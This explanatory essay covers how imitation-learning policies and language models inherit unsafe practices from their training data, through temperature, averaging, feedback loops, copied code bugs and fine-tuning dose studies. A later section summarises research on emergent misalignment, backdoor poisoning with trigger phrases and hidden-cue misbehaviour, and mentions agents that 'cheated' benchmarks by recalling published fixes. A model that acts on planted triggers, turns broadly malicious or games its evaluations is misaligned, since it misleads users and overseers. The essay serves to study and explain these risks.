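Suppose 100 recordings show drivers passing a parked van on a narrow street. The driver leaves a gap of half a metre in 80 of them and a metre and a half in the other 20. A van door that swings out by a metre would hit the cars in the first group. No door opens in any recording, so the narrow gap is a latent hazard.

As with the rolling stops, the behaviour-cloning loss is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the recorded shares. A policy that samples its actions from those probabilities leaves half a metre in 80% of its passes.

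Developers can instead have the same trained model always take the most probable action. The policy then leaves half a metre every time. With two options, a practice needs more than 50% of the demonstrations to become universal, but with more options it can need less. If 40% of programmers build a database query by pasting in users' text, and the other 60% are split evenly among three safe methods, a policy that always takes the most probable method will paste in the text every time.

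Many robot policies output a single number for each movement instead of a set of probabilities. If developers train such a policy to minimise the squared error, it looks for the value $c$ that minimises $\sum_a p(a)(a-c)^2$, where $p(a)$ is the share of drivers who left a gap of $a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c = \sum_a p(a)\,a = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.7 \text{ metres}$$

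Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* that minimising squared error leads to the mean, whereas minimising absolute error leads to the median. Here the median gap is half a metre. The mean is 0.7 metres, a gap that no driver left and that is still too small to stop the door hitting the car.

| How the policy chooses | Gap it leaves beside the van |
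|---|---|
| Samples from its probabilities | 0.5 m in 80% of passes, 1.5 m in 20% |
| Takes the likeliest action | 0.5 m every time |
| Minimises squared error | 0.7 m every time |
| Minimises absolute error | 0.5 m every time |

A model trained to maximise the probability of the recorded actions can still average them. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) points out that if the model can represent only a single bell curve of fixed width, this training is equivalent to minimising the squared error.

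Averaging can also turn safe demonstrations into an unsafe policy. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on two demonstrations of fetching a tin of soup, which started from identical positions and passed a box on opposite sides. The policies trained with squared error and absolute error both chose a direction between the two and failed every time. Absolute error did not help because, with one demonstration on each side, every value between them is a median. The same designs always succeeded when trained on two detours with no box in the way.

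Sampling was hardly better in this experiment. Flow matching, a common sampling method, never succeeded with the box in place, and Wang and colleagues' own method succeeded at most 14% of the time. Two demonstrations are very little training data, so these failures are only weak evidence against sampling in general.

The contrast was clearer in a surgical robot test that Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues describe in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026). The demonstrations showed two ways of grasping a piece of bowel, both of which avoided a delicate region. A policy that averaged them grasped the delicate region in all 20 trials, a mistake that an auditor would not find in any of the recordings. A flow-matching policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, and a policy that settled on one of the two grasps succeeded in 17.

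### Policies that sample only partly

Flow matching and the related diffusion method start from random noise and transform it into an action, so in principle they can reproduce every practice in the data. Datres and colleagues proved a limit on this. Let $N$ be the number of distinct practices that a policy follows with a probability above some threshold $\tau$. Then

$$N \le 1 + C_\tau \frac{L}{\Delta}$$

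where $\Delta$ is the distance between the practices, $L$ measures how sharply the action can change when the noise changes slightly, and $C_\tau$ depends only on the threshold. Common techniques for stabilising training keep $L$ small. A policy trained with them may lose some practices altogether.

A learned policy may also produce actions that lie between practices. On two simulated navigation tasks with 16 valid routes each, the sampling policies used nearly all the routes but reached the goal properly in about a third to a half of their runs. Many of the failed runs followed a path between two routes.

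Another kind of policy has a hidden variable that can record which practice a demonstrator was following. Training penalises the information stored in this variable, with the strength of the penalty set by a weight $\beta$. On a task with two routes, the policy succeeded in 90% of runs at $\beta = 0.1$. At about 0.6, the variable no longer distinguished the routes and the policy never succeeded. ACT, a well-known robot policy of this kind, uses a default of 10, which Datres and colleagues think probably leaves only a single behaviour. Developers who choose a design meant to sample among practices may therefore get a policy that acts more like one that averages them.

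Standard robot benchmarks would rarely reveal the difference. Datres and colleagues estimated that demonstrators took an average of 1.0 to 1.2 distinct actions in similar situations in five simulated benchmarks, compared with up to 2.3 in their bowel-grasping data. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found that capturing several kinds of action does not explain why flow and diffusion policies succeed on common benchmarks. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what a policy will do where careful and careless people behave differently.

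*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) suggests that training with absolute error may smooth out noise in the demonstrations, while training with diffusion may better reproduce multiple valid actions but also risks learning poor ones.

### Why the within-context share decides

Whether a policy drops a rare practice depends on how common the practice is in each situation, not just in the data overall. Suppose that 1,000 of one million driving demonstrations (0.1%) contain an unsafe practice. If it occurs at random across all situations, about 99.9% of the demonstrations in each situation show something else. But if all 1,000 examples come from the 1,250 demonstrations on narrow streets with a parked van, 80% of the drivers there follow the practice.

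| | Spread evenly over all situations | Concentrated on narrow streets |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share in the data | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Within-context share | 0.1% | 80% |
| Policy that samples | 0.1% of all runs | 80% of runs on narrow streets |
| Policy that takes the likeliest action | Never | Every run on narrow streets |

On the same mixture of situations, the policy that takes the most likely action would follow the concentrated practice in 0.125% of all runs instead of 0.1%. This policy never passes the van carefully, although 250 drivers in the data did. An engineer who compared only the overall rates might see little cause for concern.

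The result also depends on what the policy can perceive. Suppose its camera cannot distinguish narrow streets from wide ones, and parked vans on streets of any width make up 1% of the data. If drivers always leave plenty of room on wide streets, the practice of passing too close has a within-context share of 10%, and a policy that takes the likeliest action drops it. With a better camera, the policy can recognise narrow streets, where the share is 80%, and it passes too close there every time, even though the developers have changed neither the demonstrations nor the training method.

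Real classifiers also overpredict the majority label. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) cites a dataset in which 67% of the cooking pictures are labelled as showing women. A model trained on it gave that label to 84% of cooking pictures. The figure is below 100% presumably because many pictures show clearly who is cooking, so the model doesn't have to default to the majority label.

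The tendency to drop rare practices is weaker in models that fit their training data exactly. Taori and Hashimoto describe earlier evidence that, where the data are ambiguous, such classifiers output labels in roughly the proportions found in the data, even though they always choose the most likely label. A plausible reason is that the model has memorised the unusual examples too, and copies them in similar new situations. A driving policy that had memorised its demonstrations might therefore keep some rare unsafe practices that a less closely fitted policy would drop.

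### Turning the temperature down

Many policies use a rule between sampling and taking the likeliest action. A number called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the policy favours common actions. If the model gives action $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the policy takes it with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary sampling, and as $T$ approaches zero the policy always takes the likeliest action. At $T = 0.5$ each probability is squared and then rescaled so that they sum to 1. With two options, a practice that 80% of people follow rises to

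$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 94\%$$

and one that 5% follow falls to $0.0025/0.905$, or about 0.3%.

| Within-context share in the data | $T = 2$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 5% | 19% | 5% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Under 0.001% |

A temperature above 1 makes rare practices more common. If a developer sets $T = 2$ to get more varied behaviour, a practice with a share of 0.1% becomes about thirty times as common.

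A low temperature makes common actions more common, whether or not they are safe. If only 0.5% of drivers stop fully at stop signs, as Tesla's figure suggests, a policy with $T = 0.5$ would stop fully about once in 40,000 approaches. A low temperature can also make safe alternatives rarer when they take several forms. In the database example, pasting in users' text rises from 40% to 57% at $T = 0.5$ because the programmers who avoid it use different methods.

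These calculations are only approximate for language models, because a coding agent normally applies the temperature to each token (a word or piece of a word), and a single practice may take hundreds of tokens. The temperature can therefore shift probability from one safe program to another at the first token where they differ.

### Random slips and shared habits

The same mechanism can make a policy better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when this happens. It assumes that several experts face the same situations and that a reward scores each action. With unlimited data, a model learns the average of the experts' behaviour. If it samples from that average, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. If the reward measures safety, a policy that samples this way cannot be safer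 than its safest demonstrator.

A low temperature removes this limit if the experts' errors are random. In the simplest case, a single expert takes the best action except that, with probability $\rho$, they pick an action at random. If there is one best action among $n$ possible ones, then

$$p(\text{best}) = (1-\rho) + \frac{\rho}{n}, \qquad p(\text{each other action}) = \frac{\rho}{n}$$

For any $\rho$ below 1, the best action is also the most likely one, so a policy that always takes the most likely action never errs. As the temperature falls, the learned policy's reward approaches that of the perfect policy, so it exceeds the expert's reward at some temperature above zero. For example, an expert with ten possible actions who acts at random half of the time chooses the best action 55% of the time. A policy that learned from this expert chooses it 93% of the time at $T = 0.5$.

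Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess, left out players above a chosen rating, and trained models on the rest. The training data contained only the written moves, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels.

| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
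|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear gain over 1500 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions, and in some the gain was more than 5 points. This fits the idea that weak players blunder at critical moments and that different players make different blunders.

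The researchers suggest that the third model failed to improve because better players choose more similar moves, which leaves less random error to remove. They found less variety in the stronger players' games, but could measure it only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, mainly in openings and endgames. A simpler possible explanation is that 1500 was roughly the limit for models of this size playing without a board, since none of them clearly passed it.

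Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state the condition behind these results, which is that a low temperature removes errors only if they are uncorrelated between experts. They tested it with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts agreed on the right answer to each question, while the wrong answers were scattered. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert.

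Correlation can matter more than the error rate. Suppose every demonstrator follows an unsafe practice 30% of the time on average, and the policy takes the most likely action.

| Where the unsafe practice occurs | How often the policy follows it |
|---|---|
| In every situation, among a random 30% of demonstrators | Never |
| In the same 30% of situations, among all demonstrators | 30% of the time |
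| In the same 37.5% of situations, among 80% of demonstrators | 37.5% of the time |

Idiosyncratic slips seem to fit the first row. The surgeons in the JIGSAWS recordings rarely dropped the needle while stitching, and there is probably no situation in which most of them did. Shared professional habits seem to fit the other two rows, since most surgeons in the Sichuan videos went ahead without the critical view of safety, and a policy that always chose the most likely action would never wait for it.

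Demonstrators are probably more likely to share latent hazards than other errors. Surgeons learn to avoid dropping a needle because it is an immediate nuisance, but an unsafe practice that usually does no harm can become normal for a whole group, as damaged seals did at NASA. If latent hazards are more widely shared, sampling at a low temperature would remove many visible mistakes while keeping the habits that are hardest to notice. The policy would then look more competent than its demonstrators, and people might trust it more than they should.

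Some latent hazards, however, are specific to one person. The surgeon who kept operating with an instrument that had touched his face mask was presumably unusual. A policy trained on many surgeons would probably drop that practice, but one trained mainly on his operations might repeat it. One assistant worked on nearly all of SRT-H's training gallbladders, so a personal habit of that assistant could easily have been the majority practice.

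A policy may also learn to recognise who it is imitating. Zhang and colleagues found signs that their chess model represented the players' identities based on the moves so far. A coding agent could infer from a careless first step that it is continuing a careless programmer's work. The within-context share is then the share among careless programmers, which could be far above 50% even if most programmers avoid the practice.

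Abreu and colleagues accept that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. They found that a model can still outperform all its sources if people write mainly about what they know, because the right answers then outnumber the wrong ones on each topic. For demonstrations, the equivalent condition would be that careful people supply most of the recordings in risky situations. A hospital that sends its most difficult operations to its most careful surgeons might meet this condition. Ordinary traffic doesn't meet it, because careless drivers pass parked vans as often as careful ones do.

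### When deployment brings more of the risky situations

A policy can also repeat a practice more often without changing its behaviour in any situation. Its overall rate is

$$r = \sum_c w_c \, \pi_c$$

where $w_c$ is the fraction of runs that take place in context $c$, and $\pi_c$ is how often the policy follows the practice there. The training data affect $\pi_c$, but the customers who use the policy largely determine $w_c$.

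Suppose a delivery company runs the driving policy in an old town centre, where narrow streets with parked vans make up 5% of its driving instead of 0.125%. A policy that samples its actions passes too close in 4% of its runs, which is 40 times the practice's overall share in the data. A policy that always takes the most likely action does so in 5% of its runs, 50 times that share. If a policy never follows a practice in any context, the rate stays at zero whatever the mix of contexts.

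The results on transcendence don't cover every change of this kind, because Zhang and colleagues assume that a policy meets the same conditions in use as in training, which they mention as a limitation. A different mixture of familiar situations changes only the weights $w_c$. But if a policy drifts into situations that no demonstrator faced, the recorded shares no longer predict what it will do.

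### Retraining on the policy's own output

Developers often collect new data from deployed systems, and coding agents already learn from other agents' traces. If a policy follows a practice slightly more often than people do, recordings of its behavior raise the practice's share of the next training set, and the next policy may raise it again.

With no new human data, the effect of a low temperature compounds quickly. At $T = 0.5$, a practice that 80% of people follow reaches 94% in the first policy, 99.6% in the second and 99.998% in the third. A policy that samples perfectly keeps the same rate on average, but chance can still remove rare practices, including safe ones. If each new training set holds 1,000 runs, a practice with a 0.1% share has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next set, and then no later policy can learn it.

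Taori and Hashimoto worked out when new human data keep the feedback within bounds. In each round, people supply $m$ new examples and the current model supplies $k$, and developers retrain the model on everything collected so far. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a model's rate for some behaviour can differ, on average, from the rate in its own training data. Then, in every round,

$$|\text{model's rate} - \text{human rate}| \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

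The long-run case explains the formula. Let $b$ be the eventual difference between the model and people. The model supplies a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the data, so the training set differs from human behaviour by $b\,k/(m+k)$. Training adds at most $\delta$ to that difference, so $b \le b\,k/(m+k) + \delta$, and solving for $b$ gives the bound. If the model supplies 80% of the new data and $\delta$ is one percentage point, the difference cannot exceed five points. If people stop contributing, $m$ is zero and there is no limit.

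The bound requires that people's behaviour and the mix of situations stay the same, that the model stay within $\delta$ of its training data whatever labels the feedback produces, and that its error not grow with the dataset. Sampling from a well-fitted model keeps $\delta$ small, but always taking the most likely action may not. For the practice that 80% of drivers follow on narrow streets, always taking that action makes $\delta$ at least 20 points. Five times that is 100 points, so the bound rules out nothing.

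Even regularly adding human data may not help much at a low temperature. Suppose people supply half of all new examples and the policy runs at $T = 0.5$. In the long run, the policy follows a practice about 98.6% of the time if 80% of people follow it, and 10% of the time if 40% of people do.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the feedback on three tasks. One used a set of small pictures, half of which showed dogs. When a closely fitted classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, the share it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. When it supplied half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points.

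The second task used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled as women. The first model already gave that label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. In activities where men were the majority, the share labelled as women fell below 10%. The feedback therefore strengthened the initial majority in both groups of activities.

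On the third task, a small language model completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With a method close to sampling, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the formula allowed. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a guarantee that $\delta$ stays small with beam search.

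The same training and feedback that made another unwanted behaviour more common made toxic language less common. Toxic language appeared in 23% of the original text but in only 14.5% of the first model's output. It stayed at that level with sampling but fell to 11.5% by the end with beam search.

Training the language model for five times as long made it fit its data much more closely and reduced the final number of quotation marks under beam search from 5.7 to 0.8. But it also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so longer training is not an attractive remedy for a driving or surgical policy.

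These experiments added the models' outputs to the data without filtering them. An outcome filter would remove some failures from the loop, but it would do little to stop a latent hazard from spreading.

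## What happens in experiments when a small share of the data is unsafe?

In experiments on language models, unsafe examples that make up only 1% to 5% of the training data can change a model's behavior, mostly when the test resembles those examples. No single percentage separates harmless amounts from harmful ones. Most of the evidence comes from code and chat models, often trained on examples that researchers made bad on purpose. Robot experiments have tended to mix skilled and clumsy demonstrations, so they test the effect of low skill rather than of unsafe behavior.

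### Repeating a known bug

The history of a public software project often contains both a flaw that a programmer wrote and the fix that replaced it. Researchers can give a code model the lines just before the flaw and see which version it writes.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested whether Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, would repeat known security flaws. They took 153 flaws from C and C++ projects, deleted each flaw and everything after it, and accepted Copilot's top suggestion. Three graduate students judged the suggestions that didn't exactly match either the original flaw or its fix. Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 cases (33.3%) and wrote the fix in 39 (25.5%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other 63 suggestions resembled neither the flaw nor the fix,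 and the researchers did not check them for new flaws.

Asare and colleagues tested Copilot only on cases where a human programmer had written a flaw. They concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, since the humans had written the flaw every time. But a second programmer given the same files would presumably have avoided some of the flaws too. Copilot did worst at validating input. Whenever its suggestion for such code matched either the flawed or the fixed version, it matched the flawed one.

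In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on ordinary bugs that a programmer can fix by changing one statement. They excluded bugs whose fixes also changed other code, so that the preceding lines would not favour the buggy or the fixed version. This left 16,899 bugs from Java projects. Codex, the model behind Copilot, and two other families of models usually wrote something that matched neither version. When they did match one, they produced the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix. Codex assigned the two versions about equal probability, so its confidence gave no warning of the bug.

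Such bugs occur about once in 1,600 lines, or in about 0.06% of lines, according to earlier work that Jesse and colleagues cite. But buggy code can make up a far larger share of what a model sees at the place where a bug occurred. Fixes took around 240 days, and a model trained on copies of the project from that period would have seen only the buggy line there.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test, in which seven models wrote the next line of code at the sites of 546 old Java bugs. The table shows five of the models. In the last column, a completion counts as buggy if it was closer to the old bug than to the fix.

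| Model | Wrote the exact old bug | Wrote the exact fix | Buggy completions that copied the old bug exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.84% | 27.66% | 82.61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.67% | 22.89% | 51.12% |
| GPT-4 | 10.81% | 12.27% | 38.31% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 7.69% | 10.44% | 28.57% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.30% | 6.23% | 15.00% |

GPT-4o reproduced more fixes than any other model, but also more bugs. It seems to have memorized more of the projects' history without being more likely to output the corrected version than the buggy one.

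### What newer agents remember

Coding agents of 2025 and 2026 write whole features instead of single lines, so the closest newer tests use larger tasks. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed 186 features that programmers had first written insecurely and asked agents to rewrite them. With the best combination of model and agent software, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, 57.0% of the solutions worked but only 11.8% were also secure. In one case, the agent wrote a password check for the web framework Django that returned immediately if the account had no usable password. The check works, but an attacker who times the responses can learn which usernames exist.

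Newer models do better on these tasks. The security company Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5.1 on a revised set, and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that 87.2% of its solutions worked and 37.4% were also secure. About 43% of the working solutions were secure, compared with 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because Endor Labs used different agent software, dropped tasks with overly strict tests, and gave no credit for solutions that a model recalled from its training data.

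Recall now often helps security. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), an earlier audit of several models, describes an agent that reproduced comments from a project's published security fix, although the task didn't mention them. Recall accounted for 137 of the audit's 182 confirmed cases of cheating.

Scores for another model, Claude Opus 5, suggest how much recall helps. Discounting recalled solutions lowered its share of working solutions by 18.4 points and its share of secure ones by 14.0. About three-quarters of the recalled working solutions were therefore secure, compared with 44% of the rest. But the audit detects recall by traces of the fix, so it could easily miss solutions recalled from the vulnerable version. Wu and colleagues' experts found such copies in the work of GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5.

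Zhao and colleagues did not test whether insecure solutions copied the original flaw, so we can't tell from their results whether agents repeat old flaws less often than Copilot did. Chen, Huang and colleagues come closer to Asare and colleagues' design in *SecureVibeBench*, whose 105 C and C++ tasks recreate the situations in which developers introduced vulnerabilities. They argue that a fair comparison between agents and people requires recreating those situations.

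### Mixing bad examples into fine-tuning

None of these researchers controlled the models' training data, so they could not vary how much of it was unsafe. Researchers can do so with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment.

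In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed bad examples with good ones in varying proportions, keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. The researchers also tracked a pattern of internal activity that they call the "toxic persona" feature. It rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model's answers still looked normal. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since deliberate poisoning works with much smaller fractions.

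In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck, first on their own and then with an instruction to answer inside a Python template.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python template | GPT-4.1, Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
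| 20% | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% misaligned | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The template also brought out some misaligned answers when only 5% of the data was insecure code. For GPT-4o, the rate of misaligned answers rose steeply while the share of unsafe data was small, then almost flattened. It grew by less than three percentage points as that share went from 20% to 90%.

The share of unsafe examples within each context would explain this pattern. Dubiński and colleagues' good examples were conversations, so all the code in the mixture was insecure, whether code made up 5% of the data or 90%. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so the share of insecure answers among coding examples equaled the dose. Their model had no cue that separated the two kinds of example, which may be why it took a dose of 75% to cause misalignment and why the misalignment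 then appeared without a template.

A second experiment by Dubiński and colleagues fits the same explanation. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

On some individual questions, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate dose of bad data and became less common at higher doses. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three doses to check this, and the difference was larger than chance would explain.

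The smallest unsafe share with a reported effect is 1%. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice to ordinary instruction data and tested whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. At 1%, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% compared with the model before fine-tuning, and that of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8%. In a separate test of deception, Llama's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad advice. It was 25.7% with no bad advice, 21.1% at a share of 5%, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports dishonesty at shares of 1% to 5%, but it appears to describe the same experiments, so it adds no independent support.

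One study, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025), does report a threshold, at 50% correct data, for GPT-4o fine-tuned on data that was 10% to 90% correct. The paper is hard to rely on because it describes the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another. Its tests also used a temperature of zero, which tends to hide less common behaviour.

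The effect depends on the model as well as on the share of unsafe data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models fine-tuned on insecure code and finds that larger models generally became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. The smallest models, including the Llama model that Hu and colleagues used, barely changed.

Across these studies, the share of unsafe data at which harm first appears ranges from 1% to 75%, so there is no general threshold. Some apparent thresholds may also be too high because the tests were too small to detect rare harm at lower shares. Dubiński and colleagues collected 2,400 answers for most of the shares they tested. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 answers, a test of that size would have a 79% chance of detecting no misbehavior.

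These experiments are an imperfect guide to latent hazards because they measure malice on other topics, not how often the model repeats the original practice. The results also depend on the apparent reason for the bad examples. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues later found misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 after the same training, but only 7.1% of the time and only when the question resembled the training requests.

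Programmers' careless shortcuts usually have innocent explanations too, so a model trained on such shortcuts may be less likely to become malicious in general. It could still learn to take them.

### Does the number or the percentage matter?

In a dataset of fixed size, the number of bad examples and their percentage rise together. The 25% in Wang and colleagues' experiment was 1,500 examples, and the 1% in Hu and colleagues' was about 100 if they added those to 10,000 ordinary ones. To separate the effects of number and percentage, researchers have to keep the number of bad examples fixed while changing the amount of other data.

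In a 2025 study of data poisoning, Souly and colleagues planted documents in the training data that taught language models to misbehave after a particular phrase. Roughly the same number of documents, in the low hundreds, was enough for models of very different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

This result doesn't carry over directly to accidental habits. Suppose a dataset contains $k$ bad examples and $N$ good ones, and that a fraction $f$ of the good ones come from the same context as the bad ones. The within-context share of the bad practice is then

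$$\frac{k}{k + fN}$$

An attacker chooses a phrase that appears in no ordinary text, so $f$ is zero and 100% of the examples containing it are bad, however large $N$ becomes. When a careless driver rolls through a stop sign, the data also contains careful drivers at stop signs, and each careful stop makes rolling through less typical. The table shows the effect with 250 bad examples if 0.1% of good demonstrations share their context.

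| | One million good examples | 20 million good examples |
|---|---|---|
| 250 planted examples with a unique cue | 100% | 100% |
| 250 careless demonstrations, with only careful ones added | 20% | 1.2% |
| A habit of 20% of people, with more of their recordings added | 20% | 20% |

The last row is the usual case for a latent hazard, since more ordinary driving adds rolling stops in the same proportion. For such habits, the percentage of unsafe examples within the context predicts a policy's behavior better than the number of examples does. The number still matters because a policy needs enough examples to learn that the context differs from others.

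A habit learned by accident can also depend on a distinctive cue. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier dataset in which 90 questions about personal details had answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer was harmless by itself, and all 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. These examples made up 3% of the data, and the other 3,000 were ordinary. After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 behaved normally, but when a question asked for the unusual format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

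Real recordings contain accidental cues like this. One hospital's videos might have a border that no other hospital's have, or one programmer might lay out files in an unusual way. If that programmer also writes passwords into source code, a policy could learn to do the same whenever it sees that layout. Adding other programmers' careful work to the data would not help much unless some of them used the same layout.

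### The only example of its kind

Some contexts are so rare that a dataset contains only one example. In 2020, Feldman argued that a model often has to memorise such examples to be accurate. Many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning many rare categories that together make up a substantial part of the data. A category that appears once in training is likely to appear again in use, and the single example is the only specific information the model has about it.

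Suppose a driving dataset holds 10,000 demonstrations, and 2,000 of them each show a situation that appears nowhere else in the data, such as passing a horse-drawn carriage in the rain. If each of these situations comes up about once in every 10,000 new trips, together they occur in about a fifth of new trips. A policy that treated every one-off demonstration as noise would have no example to follow in these situations.

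A model cannot distinguish a useful rare example from a one-off mistake using the data alone. If the only driver who passed a carriage left too little room, the unsafe pass makes up 100% of the examples in that context, so training favors copying it. Training methods that make the policy ignore such examples would also make it ignore a lone example of a driver correctly slowing down for a loose horse.

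Feldman's argument is about what an accurate model has to do when its data has a long tail. It doesn't prove that any particular driving or surgical policy memorises its demonstrations. GPT-4o's exact copies of old bugs show that a large model can memorise specific lines of code, but those lines may have appeared more than once in its training data, since many copies of popular projects exist.

### Robots trained on good and poor demonstrations

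Robot researchers have also studied how mixed demonstrations affect a policy, but they mostly measure whether the robot completes its task. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define a good dataset as one that keeps the trained policy in the same situations as its demonstrator. They prove a limit on how far the two can drift apart in a run of $H$ steps:

$$D_{KL}(\rho_A, \rho_E) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_A^t}\left[D_{KL}(\pi_A(\cdot|s), \pi_E(\cdot|s))\right]$$

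The left side is the difference between the situations that the policy ($\rho_A$) and the demonstrator ($\rho_E$) encounter. The term in square brackets is the difference between their actions in a situation $s$ that the policy reaches at step $t$. Each difference in actions is weighted in proportion to the number of steps left, so in a run of ten steps, a difference at the first step counts ten times as much as one at the last.

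The researchers added noise to robot datasets and separately measured the properties of datasets recorded from people and machines. In several of the human datasets, success was often lower when actions were less consistent. A wider variety of situations did not always help.

By this definition, a shared unsafe habit such as the rolling stop can count as good data, while the few drivers who stop fully make the dataset less consistent. The definition works for clumsiness, which varies from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't account for the harm a consistent action might do.

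Artificial noise may not represent human mistakes well. *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Ghattas and Begum, 2025) reports that errors in lay users' demonstrations differ from added noise. It also notes that discarding a whole failed demonstration loses its useful parts. However, the study measures only the robot's success rate, over 150 runs.

Zimmerlin and colleagues' experiment on braking for pedestrians is more relevant because it measured collisions. However, it compared two versions of the simulated expert and did not vary the share of unsafe demonstrations.

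Few studies have tested unsafe practices that occurred naturally in human recordings at rates below 1%. The bug studies use natural mistakes but can't control their share of the data, and the fine-tuning studies, which can control the share, mostly use bad examples written for the purpose. A direct test would vary the share of similar demonstrations that contain a real habit, such as a surgeon cutting before confirming the anatomy, and count how often each trained policy repeats it.

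Such a test would need about 23,500 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that follows a practice 0.1% of the time from one that follows it 0.2% of the time. That many runs is feasible for a coding agent or a simulated car, but not for a surgical robot that needs a new gallbladder for every run.

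## Why can an action that was safe for a human be unsafe for the policy that copies it?

A person's action can be safe because she knows, hears or feels something that the recording leaves out, or because she notices and corrects her own small errors in time. A policy may copy the action without having that information or skill, so even a careful demonstration can train an unsafe policy.

### When the recording leaves out the reason

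Cameras and logs capture what people did, but usually not the information that made it safe. They usually miss the eye contact a driver makes with a pedestrian before pulling out in front of him, the resistance a surgeon feels before she stops pulling on tissue, and the conversation in which a colleague tells a programmer that the database she is about to delete is a test copy.

Suppose a programmer's recorded sessions include 100 databases that she had to clear. She knew that 95 were test copies and deleted them at once. The other five were live, so she backed them up first. If nothing in the recordings distinguishes the two kinds, behaviour cloning learns an average over them:

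$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_h P(h \mid o)\,P(a \mid o, h)$$

Here $o$ is what the policy observes, $a$ is the action, and $h$ is the hidden fact of whether the database is live. The policy deletes a database without backing it up first 95% of the time, whether or not it is live. The programmer never did this to a live database, but the policy does so in 4.75% of its runs. A policy that always takes the most likely action deletes every live database without backing it up first.

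In a causal diagram of this example, an arrow runs from the database's status to the programmer's action, because she took the status into account. Two more arrows run to the outcome, one from the status and one from the action, because losing the database does harm only if it is live. Training a policy that cannot observe the status removes only the first arrow, so the action no longer depends on the status but the outcome still does.

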